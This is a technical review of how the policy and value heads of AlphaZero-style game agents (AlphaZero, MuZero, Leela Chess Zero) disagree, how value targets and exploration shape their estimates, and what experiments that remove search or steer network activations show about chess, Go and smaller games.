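AlphaZero's value head learns from games in which both sides ran 800 search simulations per move, so it estimates results for players that search. The policy head playing without search is much weaker. Leela's policy head, for example, solves 99.9% of mate-in-one puzzles on its own, but only 58% of mates in five. If the value head rates a mate in five as won, that estimate is accurate for an agent that searches well enough to find the mate, but too high for the policy head alone.

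Suppose move A wins 90% of games with search and 50% without, while move B wins 80% with search and 75% without. If all other games are losses, a perfect value head rates A at +0.8 and B at +0.6, but B is the better choice for the raw network. AlphaZero's two heads would normally still agree on A, because the policy head also learns from the search. If someone retrained only the policy head to play without search, it should switch to B, and the heads would then disagree for a good reason. Miłosz and colleagues retrained the Leela network for play without search, though they updated both heads.

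Search-based training can instead take its value targets from games played by the policy network alone. Expert Iteration, a similar method developed in parallel for the board game Hex, did this.

### Exploratory moves in the results

Because AlphaZero uses random move selection and root noise in training, its value head learns the average result of an agent that sometimes explores.

In *Value targets in off-policy AlphaZero*, Willemsen, Baier and Kaisers isolated the problem in a corridor of eight cells. Moving right to the end earns a reward of 0.1. The other two moves end the game immediately, one with a reward of 0 and the other with −1, so the best policy is to move right every time.

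Suppose exploration sends the agent into the −1 exit on 2% of its moves, and otherwise it moves right. When it starts seven moves from the end, it gets there 87% of the time, so its average reward is 0.87 × 0.1 − 0.13, or about −0.045. An agent eight moves from the end can step right into a cell with a value of −0.045 or leave with 0, so a value head that has learned these averages exactly will rate leaving higher. A long enough search finds the 0.1 at the end of the corridor and trains the policy head to move right. With a short search, the policy head may learn to leave as well, and then the heads agree but the agent misses the reward.

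Willemsen and colleagues trained a version of AlphaZero on the corridor, using tables instead of a network and 100 simulations per move. After 40,000 games with the original value target, the agent had not learned a policy that moved right in every cell. It had reached a cell near the far end only 14 times.

### Other value targets

The same experiment compared three alternatives that take the value target from the search tree instead of the final result. They differ in how much exploration affects the target. MuZero's target for Atari games is another compromise.

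| Value target | How the program computes it | Exploration that remains |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Final result of the game | All later moves of the real game |
| Soft-Z | Search's average value for the position | Exploratory visits throughout the tree |
| A0C | Search's average value after the most visited move | Exploratory visits below that move |
| A0GB (greedy backup) | Value at the end of the most visited line in the tree | None along that line |
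| MuZero in Atari | Ten real rewards, then the search value ten steps later | Ten real moves, then visits in the later search |

Only the agent using the greedy backup, which Willemsen and colleagues proposed, learned to move right in every cell. It also reached the cell near the far end 540 times. The original agent's value estimates were too low, which kept it away from the positions that could have corrected them.

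The greedy backup produces targets that are less biased but noisier than soft-Z's. Soft-Z averages hundreds of evaluations, while the greedy backup relies on a single one at the end of a line, where the search has made few visits.

In Connect Four and a small version of the board game Breakthrough, agents trained on any of the three alternatives learned faster and finished stronger than agents trained on the original target. The three alternatives differed only marginally in performance, even though only one of them removes exploration completely. The gain may therefore come as much from avoiding the noise of single game results as from removing exploratory moves. The greedy backup was also less sensitive to the training temperature than the original target was.

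MuZero needed a different value target for Atari because the games can last half an hour and give rewards throughout. Schrittwieser and colleagues used the same discounted sum as in the search's backup, with two changes. The rewards are the real ones from the next n steps instead of predicted ones, and the value of the state reached after those steps comes from the search instead of the value head. Using an estimate in place of later results is called bootstrapping. In Atari, n is 10 and the discount factor γ is 0.997. In board games MuZero still uses the final result, so the causes described for AlphaZero apply there unchanged.

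Bootstrapping limits the direct effect of exploratory moves to the next ten steps. MuZero also lowers the temperature during Atari training, from 1 to 0.5 and finally 0.25, so later games contain fewer such moves. But bootstrapping also makes the value target depend on the network's own estimates. Since γ¹⁰ is 0.97, a search value 100 points too high makes the target 97 points too high. Both heads learn from searches that use the same value head, which may make them more consistent with each other without making them more accurate.

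A variant called MuZero Reanalyze runs new searches on old positions and uses the results as policy targets in 80% of updates. Its value target uses five real rewards instead of ten, and these still come from actions that an older version of the agent took. The policy head can therefore learn from a newer version of the agent than the value head does.

The chess system in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* makes a smaller change, blending at most 10% of the search value into the final result. It also multiplies the target by 0.998 for each remaining move by either side, so a win 100 moves away counts as about 0.82. The project did not establish whether this discount helps.

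### Rare positions

The search can train the policy head to avoid a move without correcting the value head's estimate of it. Suppose the value head rates the position after a move at +0.8 for the player who made it, but the search finds a reply that makes the move a loss. The move ends up with 1% of the visits, so each search from this position trains the policy head to give it a low probability. The value head gets a result from the position after the move only when the agent plays it, which happens about 1% of the time at a temperature of 1. If the agent always plays its most visited move, it never plays this one, and only training on similar positions can correct the +0.8 rating. As a possible remedy, Willemsen and colleagues suggest also training the value head on positions from the search tree.

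Grupen and colleagues tested a trained AlphaZero on every legal position in tic-tac-toe. It played optimally, but its value errors were largest in positions it had rarely or never visited in training. In some of these positions, the policy head chose the winning move while the value head predicted a loss. Good players seldom reach positions where one side has just blundered, so strong self-play may reduce the training data for such positions.

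The choice of which positions to keep for training can have a similar effect. An earlier version of the system in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* left the last part of long games out of its main training data and searched those positions less. The network became bad at converting winning positions, so 27–32% of games reached the length limit. Those games had no real result, so the program used a value from a shallow search instead. At the worst point, these values made up 36–38% of new value targets, including targets for positions much earlier in the games.

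### The shared trunk

Both terms of the loss also train the layers that the two heads share. A feature that helps to predict results can therefore also improve move choice, which tends to make the heads agree. But if the shared layers fail to represent something important about a position, neither head can use it, and both may make the same mistake.

Miłosz and colleagues give a possible example, a chess puzzle in which a knight sacrifice wins. The conventional chess engine Stockfish gives the sacrifice an expected score of 100%, and the alternatives 0%. The Leela network's policy head prefers another move, and its value head gives the sacrifice an expected score of 3% and the alternatives 6–7%, so the two heads agree in wrongly favoring other moves. A single position cannot establish that the shared layers caused the error, but it does show that agreement between the heads is weak evidence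 that a move is good.

The two heads also compete for the capacity of the shared layers, and the loss weights affect which head's errors those layers do most to reduce. MuZero Reanalyze lowers the weight of the value loss to 0.25, one of several changes made mainly to reuse data more often and keep the value head from overfitting.

### Benign disagreement and error

A disagreement between the heads is benign if they would still favour different moves after each had learned its own target perfectly, because their targets differ. Otherwise, at least one head is currently wrong about its target.

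The disagreement in the corridor is benign when the search is long enough. The policy head correctly favours moving right for an agent that will not explore, and the value of −0.045 is correct for an agent that will explore. More training on the same targets would not remove the disagreement.

In another of Miłosz and colleagues' puzzles, the policy head is wrong. A queen sacrifice forces mate in three moves. The value head gives an expected score of 100% after the sacrifice and at most 62% after the other candidate moves, but the policy head ranks the sacrifice third. A search that tried the sacrifice would soon send most of its visits there, so a policy head that had learned its target properly would rank it first. In five of the six puzzles they examined this way, the value head rated the winning move above the one the network played, by 17 to 50 percentage points. They chose these puzzles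 from those that retraining had fixed, so the proportion is weak evidence about chess positions in general.

The outputs of the two heads can't distinguish these cases, because in both the policy head ranks one move highest and the value head another. Telling them apart requires an outside reference, such as a perfect solver or a much deeper search, and knowing which player the value target describes.

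## Measured disagreement between the heads

In 2023, Grupen and colleagues made the first systematic attempt to measure how often and how badly the two heads disagree, which single puzzles cannot show. They trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, tic-tac-toe on a 4×4 board, and Connect Four. All three games are solved, so a computer can work out the true result of any position and compare it with the network's estimate. Training took 500,000 games in tic-tac-toe, 1.75 million on the larger board and 7.5 million in Connect Four. The search used 25 simulations per move in both versions of tic-tac-toe and 50 in Connect Four.

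### Turning values into a policy

Move probabilities and value estimates are different kinds of output, so Grupen's team converted the values into probabilities. For each legal move a, the program runs the value head on the position s_a that follows the move, and then computes

π_v(a) = exp(v(s_a)) / Σ_b exp(v(s_b))

where the sum runs over all legal moves and v has to be the value for the player choosing the move. This one-step value policy looks one move ahead and uses only the value head. The misalignment score is its Kullback–Leibler divergence from AlphaZero's policy π_p:

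KL(π_p, π_v) = Σ_a π_p(a) log( π_p(a) / π_v(a) )

The score rises when π_p assigns high probability to moves that have low probability under π_v. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms.

The paper often refers to "policy predictions", but it defines π_p as the search policy, not the policy head's output. The search looks more than one move ahead, so it can shift visits away from a position that the value head has overrated. This can raise the misalignment score even if the policy head ranked the right move first. The search can also lower the score by shifting visits from the policy head's top-ranked move to the value head's. The policy head affects the score only through the prior, although that influence is considerable with 25 or 50 simulations.

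### Testing the score

The value head's output lies between −1 and +1, so the exponentials in the formula range only from 0.37 to 2.72. Suppose a position has nine legal moves, one winning and eight losing, and the value head correctly rates the winning move +1 and the others −1. The one-step value policy gives the winning move a probability of 2.72 / (2.72 + 8 × 0.37), or 48%. If the search policy gives that move 100%, the score is log(1/0.48) = 0.73 nats, even though both policies favour the winning move.

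With k legal moves, a policy that puts all its probability on one move scores at least log(1 + (k − 1)e⁻²). This minimum is 0.59 with seven open columns in Connect Four and 1.11 with sixteen empty squares on the 4×4 board.

Ties raise the score further. All nine opening moves in tic-tac-toe lead to a draw under perfect play, so a perfect value head makes the one-step value policy uniform. An agent that always opens in the centre then scores log 9, or 2.20, even though no other move has a higher value.

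The score can also be low when the heads really do disagree. In the Connect Four position from the earlier sections, suppose the value head rates columns 5 and 2 at +0.8, column 4 at +0.1 and the other columns at 0. The policy head favours column 4, so the heads disagree. The search policy favours column 5, but the policy head gets the better score.

| Case | Same favourite move? | Score in nats |
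|---|---|---|
| Two moves, policy 55% and 45%, values 0 and +0.1 | No | 0.01 |
| Connect Four position, policy head | No | 0.48 |
| Connect Four position, search policy | Yes | 0.71 |
| One win and eight losses, all probability on the win | Yes | 0.73 |
| Nine drawn moves, all probability on the centre | Tied | 2.20 |

A sharper conversion, such as multiplying every value by 10 before taking the exponential, would remove most of the 0.73, but the score would then depend on the multiplier. It would be simpler to count the positions in which the policy head and the value head rank different moves highest, leave out ties, and record how much value the policy head's choice loses. Grupen and colleagues write that contradictions occur frequently, but they report no such count, so their experiment provides no rate of head disagreement, even for tic-tac-toe.

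### Value errors and badly judged endgames

The same experiment compared the value head's estimates with the true results, which avoids the problems with the misalignment score. The error is the squared difference between the estimate and the result. It reaches its maximum of 4 when the value head predicts a certain loss in a won position.

In tic-tac-toe, about 4% of all legal positions had errors above 3. The average generalization error was 1.44 for positions that training had rarely or never reached. A program that called every position a draw would never have an error above 1, so the value head did worse on average in these positions. The agent still played optimally, partly because the search helped compensate for the value head's errors.

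The 4×4 board and Connect Four have too many positions to check individually, so Grupen and colleagues looked for bad estimates by having a trained AlphaZero play 100,000 games against itself, always choosing the move with the lowest probability in its search policy. This led to positions that training had probably neglected. They then collected every distinct endgame position with a value error above 1.

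It found 10,241 such positions on the 4×4 board and 52,768 in Connect Four. On the 4×4 board, three separately trained networks all misjudged the positions, so the errors were not specific to one training run. The average errors were 2.63 and 2.36, and the average misalignment scores were 1.41 and 0.975. Because the positions were chosen for their bad value estimates, these results show that a weak or deliberately strange opponent could lead AlphaZero into many positions that its value head misjudges, but not that such positions are common in normal games.

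### Choosing some training moves by value

Grupen and colleagues then changed AlphaZero's training in two ways and called the combination VISA-VIS. In the VIS part, the agent picks either the search policy or the one-step value policy at random on each turn of self-play and draws its move from that policy. A move that the value head overrates therefore gets played more often, and the result of the game can correct the estimate. This addresses the problem of rare positions described in the previous section.

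The VISA part uses symmetry. Rotating or mirroring a tic-tac-toe board does not change its value, and swapping the two players' pieces reverses it. For every position in a training game, the program evaluates several such versions, finds the one whose estimate differs most from the original's, and adds it to the training data along with the original.

| Positions | Measure | AlphaZero | VISA-VIS |
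|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe | Average generalization error | 1.44 | 0.64 |
| Tic-tac-toe, all positions | Share with error above 3 | about 4% | 0.6% |
| 4×4 board, collected endgames | Average value error | 2.63 | 1.20 |
| 4×4 board, collected endgames | Misalignment score | 1.41 | 0.327 |
| Connect Four, collected endgames | Average value error | 2.36 | 1.29 |
| Connect Four, collected endgames | Misalignment score | 0.975 | 0.425 |

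With these changes, VISA-VIS reached strong play about as quickly as AlphaZero on the 4×4 board and more quickly in Connect Four.

The tic-tac-toe value errors are the most convincing of these results because they were measured against the true result in every legal position. In the larger games, the comparison favours VISA-VIS because the program selected endgames where AlphaZero made mistakes, and no similar search was made for VISA-VIS's worst positions.

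The lower misalignment scores are harder to interpret. With five open columns, a search policy that puts all its probability on one move scores at least 0.43, slightly more than VISA-VIS's average in Connect Four. An average that low requires either very few legal moves or a search policy that spreads its visits more widely. The paper's description doesn't make clear whether the one-step value policy also serves as a training target whenever it selects the move. If it does, the policy head would learn flatter probabilities, and the score could fall even if the heads still preferred the same moves.

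A further test in tic-tac-toe makes this concern more serious. Grupen's team trained another AlphaZero from random starting positions, so that its training covered the whole game. It made almost no large value errors, but its misalignment score was higher than the ordinary version's. They took this as evidence that a value head can be accurate yet inconsistent with the policy. They may be right, but the formula alone could produce the same pattern, because accurate values in tic-tac-toe contain many exact ties, and any search policy that picks one of several equally good moves gets a high misalignment score.

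### Forgotten puzzles in Leela Chess Zero

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, revised 2026) compares the two heads more directly in a much stronger program, a Leela Chess Zero network with 15 layers and about 95 million parameters. Its method, the logit lens, skips the later layers and feeds the output of an earlier one into the policy head. This gives the move the network would choose if it stopped there.

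The researchers found that an intermediate layer often ranked the solution to a chess puzzle first, but the final output ranked a different move first. They call these cases *forgotten puzzles*. Some are as short as a checkmate in two moves.

The main collection consists of Lichess chess puzzles, which come from real games and have one clearly winning line. Each puzzle is hard to solve without looking ahead, and an intermediate layer solved it but the full network did not. The policy head also had to give more than 50% to each of the solver's later moves once the earlier ones had been played. These filters left 8,648 "forgotten" puzzles. The same difficulty filters gave 23,601 puzzles that the full network solved.

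In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the value head gives a higher winning probability to the position after the correct move than to the position after the policy head's top move. Judged by winning probability, the two heads therefore disagree on the best move in at least 97.0% of these puzzles.

This figure does not show how often the heads disagree in ordinary play. The policy head gets every puzzle in the collection wrong, so the heads can agree only if the value head is wrong too. The requirement about later moves also helps the value head, because a network that can finish a combination is more likely to rate the position after the first move as winning.

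The positions are also unusual. In *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles*, Feng, Veeriah and colleagues (2025) checked a million positions from ordinary Lichess games and found a single clearly best move in only 4.3% of them. Forgetting is uncommon even among puzzles. The policy head solves 88.6% of a general set of 10,000 puzzles without search, and the numbers Sandmann and colleagues report for that set imply that around 450 of the rest are forgotten puzzles.

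### One move before, one move after

In the puzzle position itself, the value head gives the player to move, on average, a 21.6% chance of winning, 42.1% of drawing and 36.3% of losing. After the correct move, that player's chance of winning rises to 75.6%. Sandmann and colleagues therefore stress that the heads do not contradict each other about the same position. The policy head rates the move from the position before it, whereas the value head receives the position after it, and some of the disagreement comes from this extra move of look-ahead.

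They also checked whether the value head's estimates are consistent from one move to the next. The value of a position should equal the average value of the positions that follow, weighted by how often the agent plays each move. With the policy head's probabilities as weights, the average chance of winning is 23.0%, close to the direct estimate of 21.6%. More than half of that 23.0% comes from the correct move, which the policy head gives an average probability of 16.9%.

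This match is a little surprising, since the value head learns from the results of games played with search. An agent that ran the training search would play the correct move far more often than 16.9% of the time. If it did so in 93.1% of cases, the share of visits reported below, the value head's estimates after the move would imply about a 70% chance of winning. The value head is therefore much too pessimistic in the puzzle position for an agent that searches, though the error disappears one move later.

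### What the search does with forgotten puzzles

Sandmann and colleagues tested whether this disagreement was benign or whether the policy head had failed to learn its target. They ran Leela's self-play search on each puzzle, with the settings that produced the network's training data. On average, the search put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, which was also the most visited move in 99.4% of the puzzles. The policy head's median probability for that move was 15.9%. The policy head had therefore failed to learn its target for these positions, which had probably never come up in training.

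The search typically stopped after about 860 visits. Every unvisited move at the root started with the value of a certain win, so the search tried every legal move at least once. In match play, Leela uses a lower starting value and no root noise, so the researchers also tested the engine with its default match settings and a range of search budgets. They repeated the test with a version whose policy head read the second-to-last layer instead of the last. The table shows the share of puzzles in which the engine played the correct first move.

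| Search budget, in positions | Forgotten puzzles, normal network | Forgotten puzzles, second-to-last layer | Solved puzzles, second-to-last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 43.7% | 76.7% |
| 8 | 53.7% | 75.3% | 98.6% |
| 32 | 78.3% | 86.4% | 99.6% |
| 128 | 92.0% | 94.8% | 99.9% |
| 800 | 97.8% | 98.6% | 99.97% |
| 2,048 | 99.1% | 99.3% | 99.99% |

With a budget of one position, the engine plays the policy head's top move, so the normal network scores zero on the forgotten puzzles by definition. With eight positions, it solves more than half of them. The search works this quickly because the policy head usually ranks the solution below another move but still gives it a non-negligible prior. A prior of 15.9% leads to an early visit, unlike the 1% prior of move B in the earlier two-move example, and the value head then returns a good evaluation. On the puzzles it already solved without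 search, the normal network stayed at or very near 100% with every budget.

When it searches 128 positions, the engine still plays a wrong move in 8% of the forgotten puzzles, either the policy head's mistake or another one. The normal network failed to solve 71 of the 8,648 puzzles at any search budget. In a few puzzles, the value head also rates the position after the solution as lost, so the search is unlikely to keep exploring it.

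### Why the last layers drop the solution

In the main collection, 87.3% of the solutions that the network forgets involve a sacrifice, and 76.9% begin with a check. In 68.3% of the puzzles, the policy head replaces the solution with a quiet move, one that neither captures nor gives check.

Sandmann and colleagues first considered whether the network had failed to look ahead. Jenner and colleagues had found in 2024 that the same network represents future moves internally, and that these representations affect which move it chooses. Sandmann's team repeated those tests on the forgotten puzzles and got similar results. For example, a simple decoder recovered the solution's third move from the network's activations with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first just before the network's last processing step.

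They then tested whether the network drops the solution because it prefers safe play. To measure what kinds of moves each layer favoured, they used an old version of the chess engine Stockfish, which scores positions with hand-written terms for features such as king safety and threats. Later layers gave more weight to protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats, and less to attacking.

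To test whether this shift affected the answers, they altered the network's activations as it ran, which is called steering. For each Stockfish term, they calculated how the activations would have to change for the policy head to favour moves that improve that term. They then added or subtracted a multiple of that change after a chosen layer. The most effective intervention, applied just before the last layer, made the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats.

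This change raised the solve rate on the general puzzle set from 88.6% to 92.4%, measured on puzzles not used to choose the strength of the change. It solved 519 additional puzzles and lost 129. It also recovered 71.7% of the main collection of forgotten puzzles, excluding those that also appeared in the general set. Random changes of the same size helped much less.

The experiment is good evidence that a preference for safety contributes to the errors. It is weaker evidence that steering reverses a specific instance of forgetting, because with the same change the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had previously solved. Sacrifices work more often in puzzles than in ordinary positions, so making the network more aggressive should help it solve many puzzles.

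The last layer is useful overall. In a tournament without search, the full network had a rating of 2268, compared with 1670 when the policy head was applied to the second-to-last layer. Always using the earlier layer's output would solve some puzzles that the full network misses, but it would make the network much worse at chess. With a large enough search budget, an overly cautious policy head does little harm.

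### Agents compared with perfect play

In 2026, Kong and colleagues instead measured how often AlphaZero's moves match those of a perfect solver. They used Connect Four and Chomp, a game played on a rectangular grid. Players take turns picking a square and removing it along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever takes the top-left square loses.

On square boards, Chomp has a simple winning strategy. The first player takes the square diagonally next to the top-left corner, which leaves an L shape, and then mirrors the opponent's moves. In sample games on 9×9 and 10×10 boards, AlphaZero played the solver's move every time it had a winning position. No such simple strategy works on other rectangles, where AlphaZero did much worse. The next table compares AlphaZero with a version that received the extra training described below.

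| Game | Setting | AlphaZero | With solver's moves in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Full games | 78.5% | 84.9% |
| Connect Four | Random positions | 58.9% | 76.8% |
| Chomp, 9×10 | Full games | 60.9% | 94.8% |
| Chomp, 9×10 | Random positions | 50.0% | 100% |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Full games | 47.4% | 100% |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Random positions | 40.0% | 82.9% |

The figures for random positions come from only 34 to 56 positions per game. The Connect Four standard is also strict, because a move counts as a mistake if it wins more slowly or loses faster than the solver's choice. The Connect Four agent trained on only 14,000 games, compared with 7.5 million in the experiment by Grupen and colleagues, so a longer run might have matched the solver more often.

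These percentages describe complete agents with search, so they do not show whether the policy head or the value head caused a mistake, or whether the two heads disagreed. In the 60 Connect Four test games, the player to move went on to win from 117 of the 814 positions (14.4%) that the solver classified as lost for that player. When this happens in a training game, the value head learns to rate a lost position as a win, which is a reasonable estimate of the result between two imperfect agents but wrong under perfect play.

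For the last column of the table, Kong and colleagues added a loss term that trains the policy head on the solver's best moves, and left the search and value targets unchanged. On the 10×11 Chomp board, the resulting agent made no mistakes in 60 full games, but it missed the solver's move in 6 of 35 random positions. As in tic-tac-toe, perfect play from the starting position did not guarantee good judgement in positions that such play avoids. The researchers did not compare the policy and value heads, so it is unknown whether the added training made the two heads agree more or less.

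### The gap between prior and search as a measure of surprise

The difference between the policy head's output and the search result can also be used to score chess puzzles. Feng and colleagues at Google DeepMind wanted to generate puzzles with counter-intuitive solutions. One of their candidate measures for scoring them automatically takes the move that AlphaZero's search visits most and subtracts the policy head's probability for that move from its share of the visits. A move with a 5% policy probability and 90% of the visits scores 0.85. In a typical forgotten puzzle, the gap would be around 0.8.

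Unlike the misalignment score, this gap is close to zero when the search simply confirms a confident prior, so it does not make agreement look like conflict. But the gap measures how much the search changed the prior, which is not the same as disagreement between the heads. The value head may have favoured the move from the start, or only after the search had gone several moves deeper.

The gap was a poor guide to which puzzles people find counter-intuitive. The researchers tuned the scores on 84 positive and negative examples, then tested them on 41 more, measuring how well each score placed the counter-intuitive puzzles at the top of the list. On the test examples, a random order would score about 0.55 on average. Two measures that tracked the gap during AlphaZero's search scored 0.47 and 0.44. The search depth at which Stockfish first found the solution scored 0.74.

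One candidate formula gave the original gap a weight of 0.1. It gave a weight of 1.0 to each of two simple facts about the position: whether the player is in check and how much material the solution captures. The final formula dropped the gap and relied mainly on Stockfish's search depth. The test set is small, but these results give little reason to think a move to which AlphaZero's policy head assigns a low probability will surprise a human player.

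## What play looks like when one part is removed

Forgotten puzzles show the search correcting the policy head in selected positions. To find out how much each part contributes to play in general, researchers have removed one part and measured how much worse the agent plays.

The effect of removing search depends on when it is removed. An agent that loses search only after training still has weights trained on the results of thousands or millions of searches, while training without search produces different weights.

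### AlphaGo Zero without its search

In 2017, Silver and colleagues entered AlphaGo Zero's raw network in a tournament against the full program and several older ones. The raw network always played the policy head's top move and was rated 3,055 Elo. The full program searched for five seconds per move and was rated 5,185.

The raw network was nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. That version had a rating of 3,144 and searched on 176 graphics processors. The raw network was still 2,130 points behind the full AlphaGo Zero, and by the Elo formula, a player that far behind wins about one game in 200,000.

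This gap combines two losses, because without search the agent cannot look ahead and its value head no longer affects the choice of move. A simple way to separate the two losses is to test a one-step value player, which ignores the policy head and always plays the top move of the one-step value policy described earlier.

### One head at a time in chess

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero with policy alone, with one-step value, and with 400 simulations per move. Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Chessformer*, tested two other Leela networks, an older convolutional one and a new transformer, with policy alone and with one-step value. The same reference program had a rating of 2299 in both tournaments, so the ratings are roughly comparable. Each cell shows the Elo rating and the share of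 10,000 chess puzzles solved.

| Network | Policy head alone | One-step value | 400 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777, 56.1% | 1992, 82.0% | 2470, 95.6% |
| Leela T82 | 2292, 88.6% | 2418, 95.9% | 2858, 99.6% |
| Leela, convolutional | 2096, 82.1% | 2168, 92.5% | not tested |
| Leela, Chessformer | 2374, 93.5% | 2466, 97.2% | not tested |

The one-step value player beats the policy head in all four networks, by 72 to 215 points. However, the comparison favours the value head, because the value player runs the network once for every legal move instead of once per turn. Monroe and colleagues estimate that this takes 20 times as much computation. The value player also uses the rules of chess to work out each new position.

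Looking further ahead adds more strength than switching between the policy and value heads. Going from one-step value evaluation to 400 simulations gains 478 points for AlphaZero and 440 for Leela T82. In tests by Ruoss and colleagues, both versions of Leela took about 116 milliseconds per move, partly because the one-step version evaluated its moves one after another.

Networks playing without search have also improved. Chessformer's one-step value player is about as strong as AlphaZero with 400 simulations. Monroe and colleagues trained the network on games that another Leela network had played with a search of 600 positions per move, so it has learned much of what such a search finds. Search still helps it. In the full Leela engine, the new network was over 100 Elo points stronger than the convolutional one, and it beat Stockfish in several tournaments.

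Removing the search does not remove all look-ahead. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner et al., 2024) presents evidence that Leela's network represents future moves internally. It also reports that a bot using only a Leela policy head reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, far better than most amateurs but below the best humans. The policy-only bot that Sandmann and colleagues ran on Lichess had ratings between 2099 and 2306, depending on the time limit.

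Ratings on Lichess depend heavily on the opponents. Ruoss and colleagues' largest network was rated 2299 against bots and 2895 against humans. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) reports that another Leela network, BT4, won 5–0 against a human rated above 2100 using only its policy. That is a strong result, but it does not establish the grandmaster level claimed in the title, since a grandmaster needs a rating of 2500.

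### Learning values or learning moves

AlphaZero's two heads learn from different data, so it is hard to tell whether values are a better basis for choosing moves in general. Ruoss and colleagues tested this by training three copies of a small transformer on positions from human games, labelled by Stockfish. One copy learned to predict the winning chances in each position, another the winning chances after each possible move, and the third, trained by *behavioural cloning*, only Stockfish's top move.

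| What the network learned | Elo, same games | Elo, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Value of each move | +492 | +252 |
| Value of each position | +257 | +264 |
| Best move only | 0 | 0 |

The ratings in each column are relative to the network that learned only the best move. When all three networks trained on the same million games, the one that learned the value of each move was strongest, but it also had about 30 times as many examples because each legal move in a position provided one. When each network had 40 million examples, the two value networks were equally strong and the best-move network was still about 250 points weaker.

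Ruoss and colleagues suspect that the cloned network did worse because its training data didn't include how good the other moves were. They expect that training on a full distribution over moves would largely close the gap. AlphaZero's policy head learns from the full distribution of the search's visit counts, so its disadvantage should be smaller than 250 points.

Playing by value alone can also produce odd behaviour in won positions. The training data counted every forced mate as a 100% chance of winning, however long it took, so several moves often shared the top value. In one game, the network passed up a mate in three for a mate in five. It could keep switching between winning plans, and sometimes draw or even lose as a result. Ruoss and colleagues worked around this by letting Stockfish choose whenever the top five moves all had a value above 99%. A small discount for slower wins, like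 the one in the chess project described earlier, would also break these ties.

### MuZero with search in only some phases

All the chess networks above learned with the help of a search or Stockfish. In 2020, Hamrick and colleagues also removed the search from parts of MuZero's training. They distinguished three uses of search: producing targets for the policy head, choosing actions during training, and choosing actions in the final test.

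The experiments used eight tasks. Three were maze or action games (Ms. Pac-Man, Hero and the small maze game Minipacman), and three were simulated control problems (Acrobot, Cheetah and Humanoid). The other two were 9×9 Go and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can get permanently stuck. The full agent solved 97% of Sokoban levels and won 72% of its Go games against Pachi, a program that plays at strong amateur level.

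The table gives the median score over all tasks, with ten training runs per task. A network with random weights scores 0% and full MuZero scores 100%.

| Policy targets | Actions in training | Actions in the test | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step look-ahead | Policy head | Policy head | 46.7% |
| Full search | Policy head | Policy head | 68.5% |
| One-step look-ahead | Full search | Policy head | 66.7% |
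| Full search | Full search | Policy head | 90.3% |
| Full search | Full search | Full search | 100% |

Search during training raised the median score by 44 percentage points, and search at test time added only 10 more. During training, search gave the agent both better targets to learn from and better actions to take. The targets mattered more in Cheetah, Sokoban and Go, while the actions mattered more in the other five tasks because they led the agent to more useful situations to learn from.

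The median doesn't show how much the results differed between tasks. Searching at test time made little difference in most of them but was crucial in Acrobot and Go, which fits the very large gap that Silver and colleagues found. In a further experiment on the seven tasks other than Go, searching at test time added 7.4 points.

### Shallow trees and larger budgets

Hamrick and colleagues next varied how deep the search could go during training, and tested the resulting policy heads without search. A tree only two moves deep was enough for reasonable results, even in Go and Sokoban, where they had expected deep search to matter. Deeper trees still helped somewhat in Go, Sokoban, Acrobot and Ms. Pac-Man, but they hurt in Minipacman. The selection rule also mattered less than expected. Using it only at the root, and drawing all later moves from the policy head, made no measurable difference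 except in Go.

More simulations during training generally helped, up to a point. Two simulations per move were enough to learn well in Ms. Pac-Man, and later for Gumbel MuZero even in 9×9 Go. Hamrick and colleagues also concluded that it may be sensible to skip search at test time in many tasks. This applies less to chess, where later results showed that 400 simulations added over 500 Elo points to Leela's policy head, which was already very strong.

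Extra search after training did not reliably help either. With 625 simulations per move, more than ten times the usual number in most tasks, the median score fell 4.7 points below the normal agent's. MuZero's learned model was not the main limit, since replacing it with an exact simulator gained only about 2 points, although the model's errors probably build up over long predicted sequences.

### Search without the policy head

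In the same study, Hamrick and colleagues tested search that ignores the policy head. They replaced the tree search of trained agents with breadth-first search, which tries all actions at one depth before going deeper. Sokoban has five actions, so after five simulations the search has tried each action once. The agent then plays the action with the highest value, just as the one-step value player does.

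In chess, a player that uses the value head without the policy head beats the policy head alone. In Sokoban it did much worse than the policy head alone, and its performance collapsed in the other tasks too. The collapse also occurred with an exact simulator, so the value head is the only learned part that could have caused it.

Hamrick and colleagues attribute this to the value head being least accurate after actions the agent rarely takes. Normal search seldom tries those actions because their prior is low, but breadth-first search always tries them. The tasks may also differ in how much accuracy they require. A bad chess move can lose a queen, but a wasted step in Sokoban often makes little difference, so the actions' values are close and a small error can change which one looks best. Whatever the reason, a value head that works well inside a search may not choose good actions by itself.

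The policy and value heads also limit how well search works in new situations. Hamrick and colleagues trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. With the learned model, search helped slightly up to 125 simulations, then hurt performance. An exact simulator helped more, especially for agents trained on few mazes, but they still scored far below agents trained directly on the new mazes. Even with the simulator, scores began to fall at 3,125 simulations.

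### What a tactical prior leaves behind

Hamrick and colleagues switched the whole search on and off. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *When Search Teaches Style*, switched only one component on and off, a set of hand-written tactical rules that change the prior at the root, to find out whether the network learns the tactics or depends on the rules to supply them.

The experiments used Go on a 19×19 board and Gomoku, where the goal is to get five stones in a row, on a 9×9 board. The rules detect immediate threats, such as four stones in a row or a group about to be captured. The soft version multiplies the prior of a good tactical move by up to 11 in Gomoku and 55 in Go. The forced version restricts the search to urgent moves whenever there are any. The rules can affect the network's weights only through the search's visit counts and the positions that come up in its games. They do not act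 on the rewards, the value head or the network's input.

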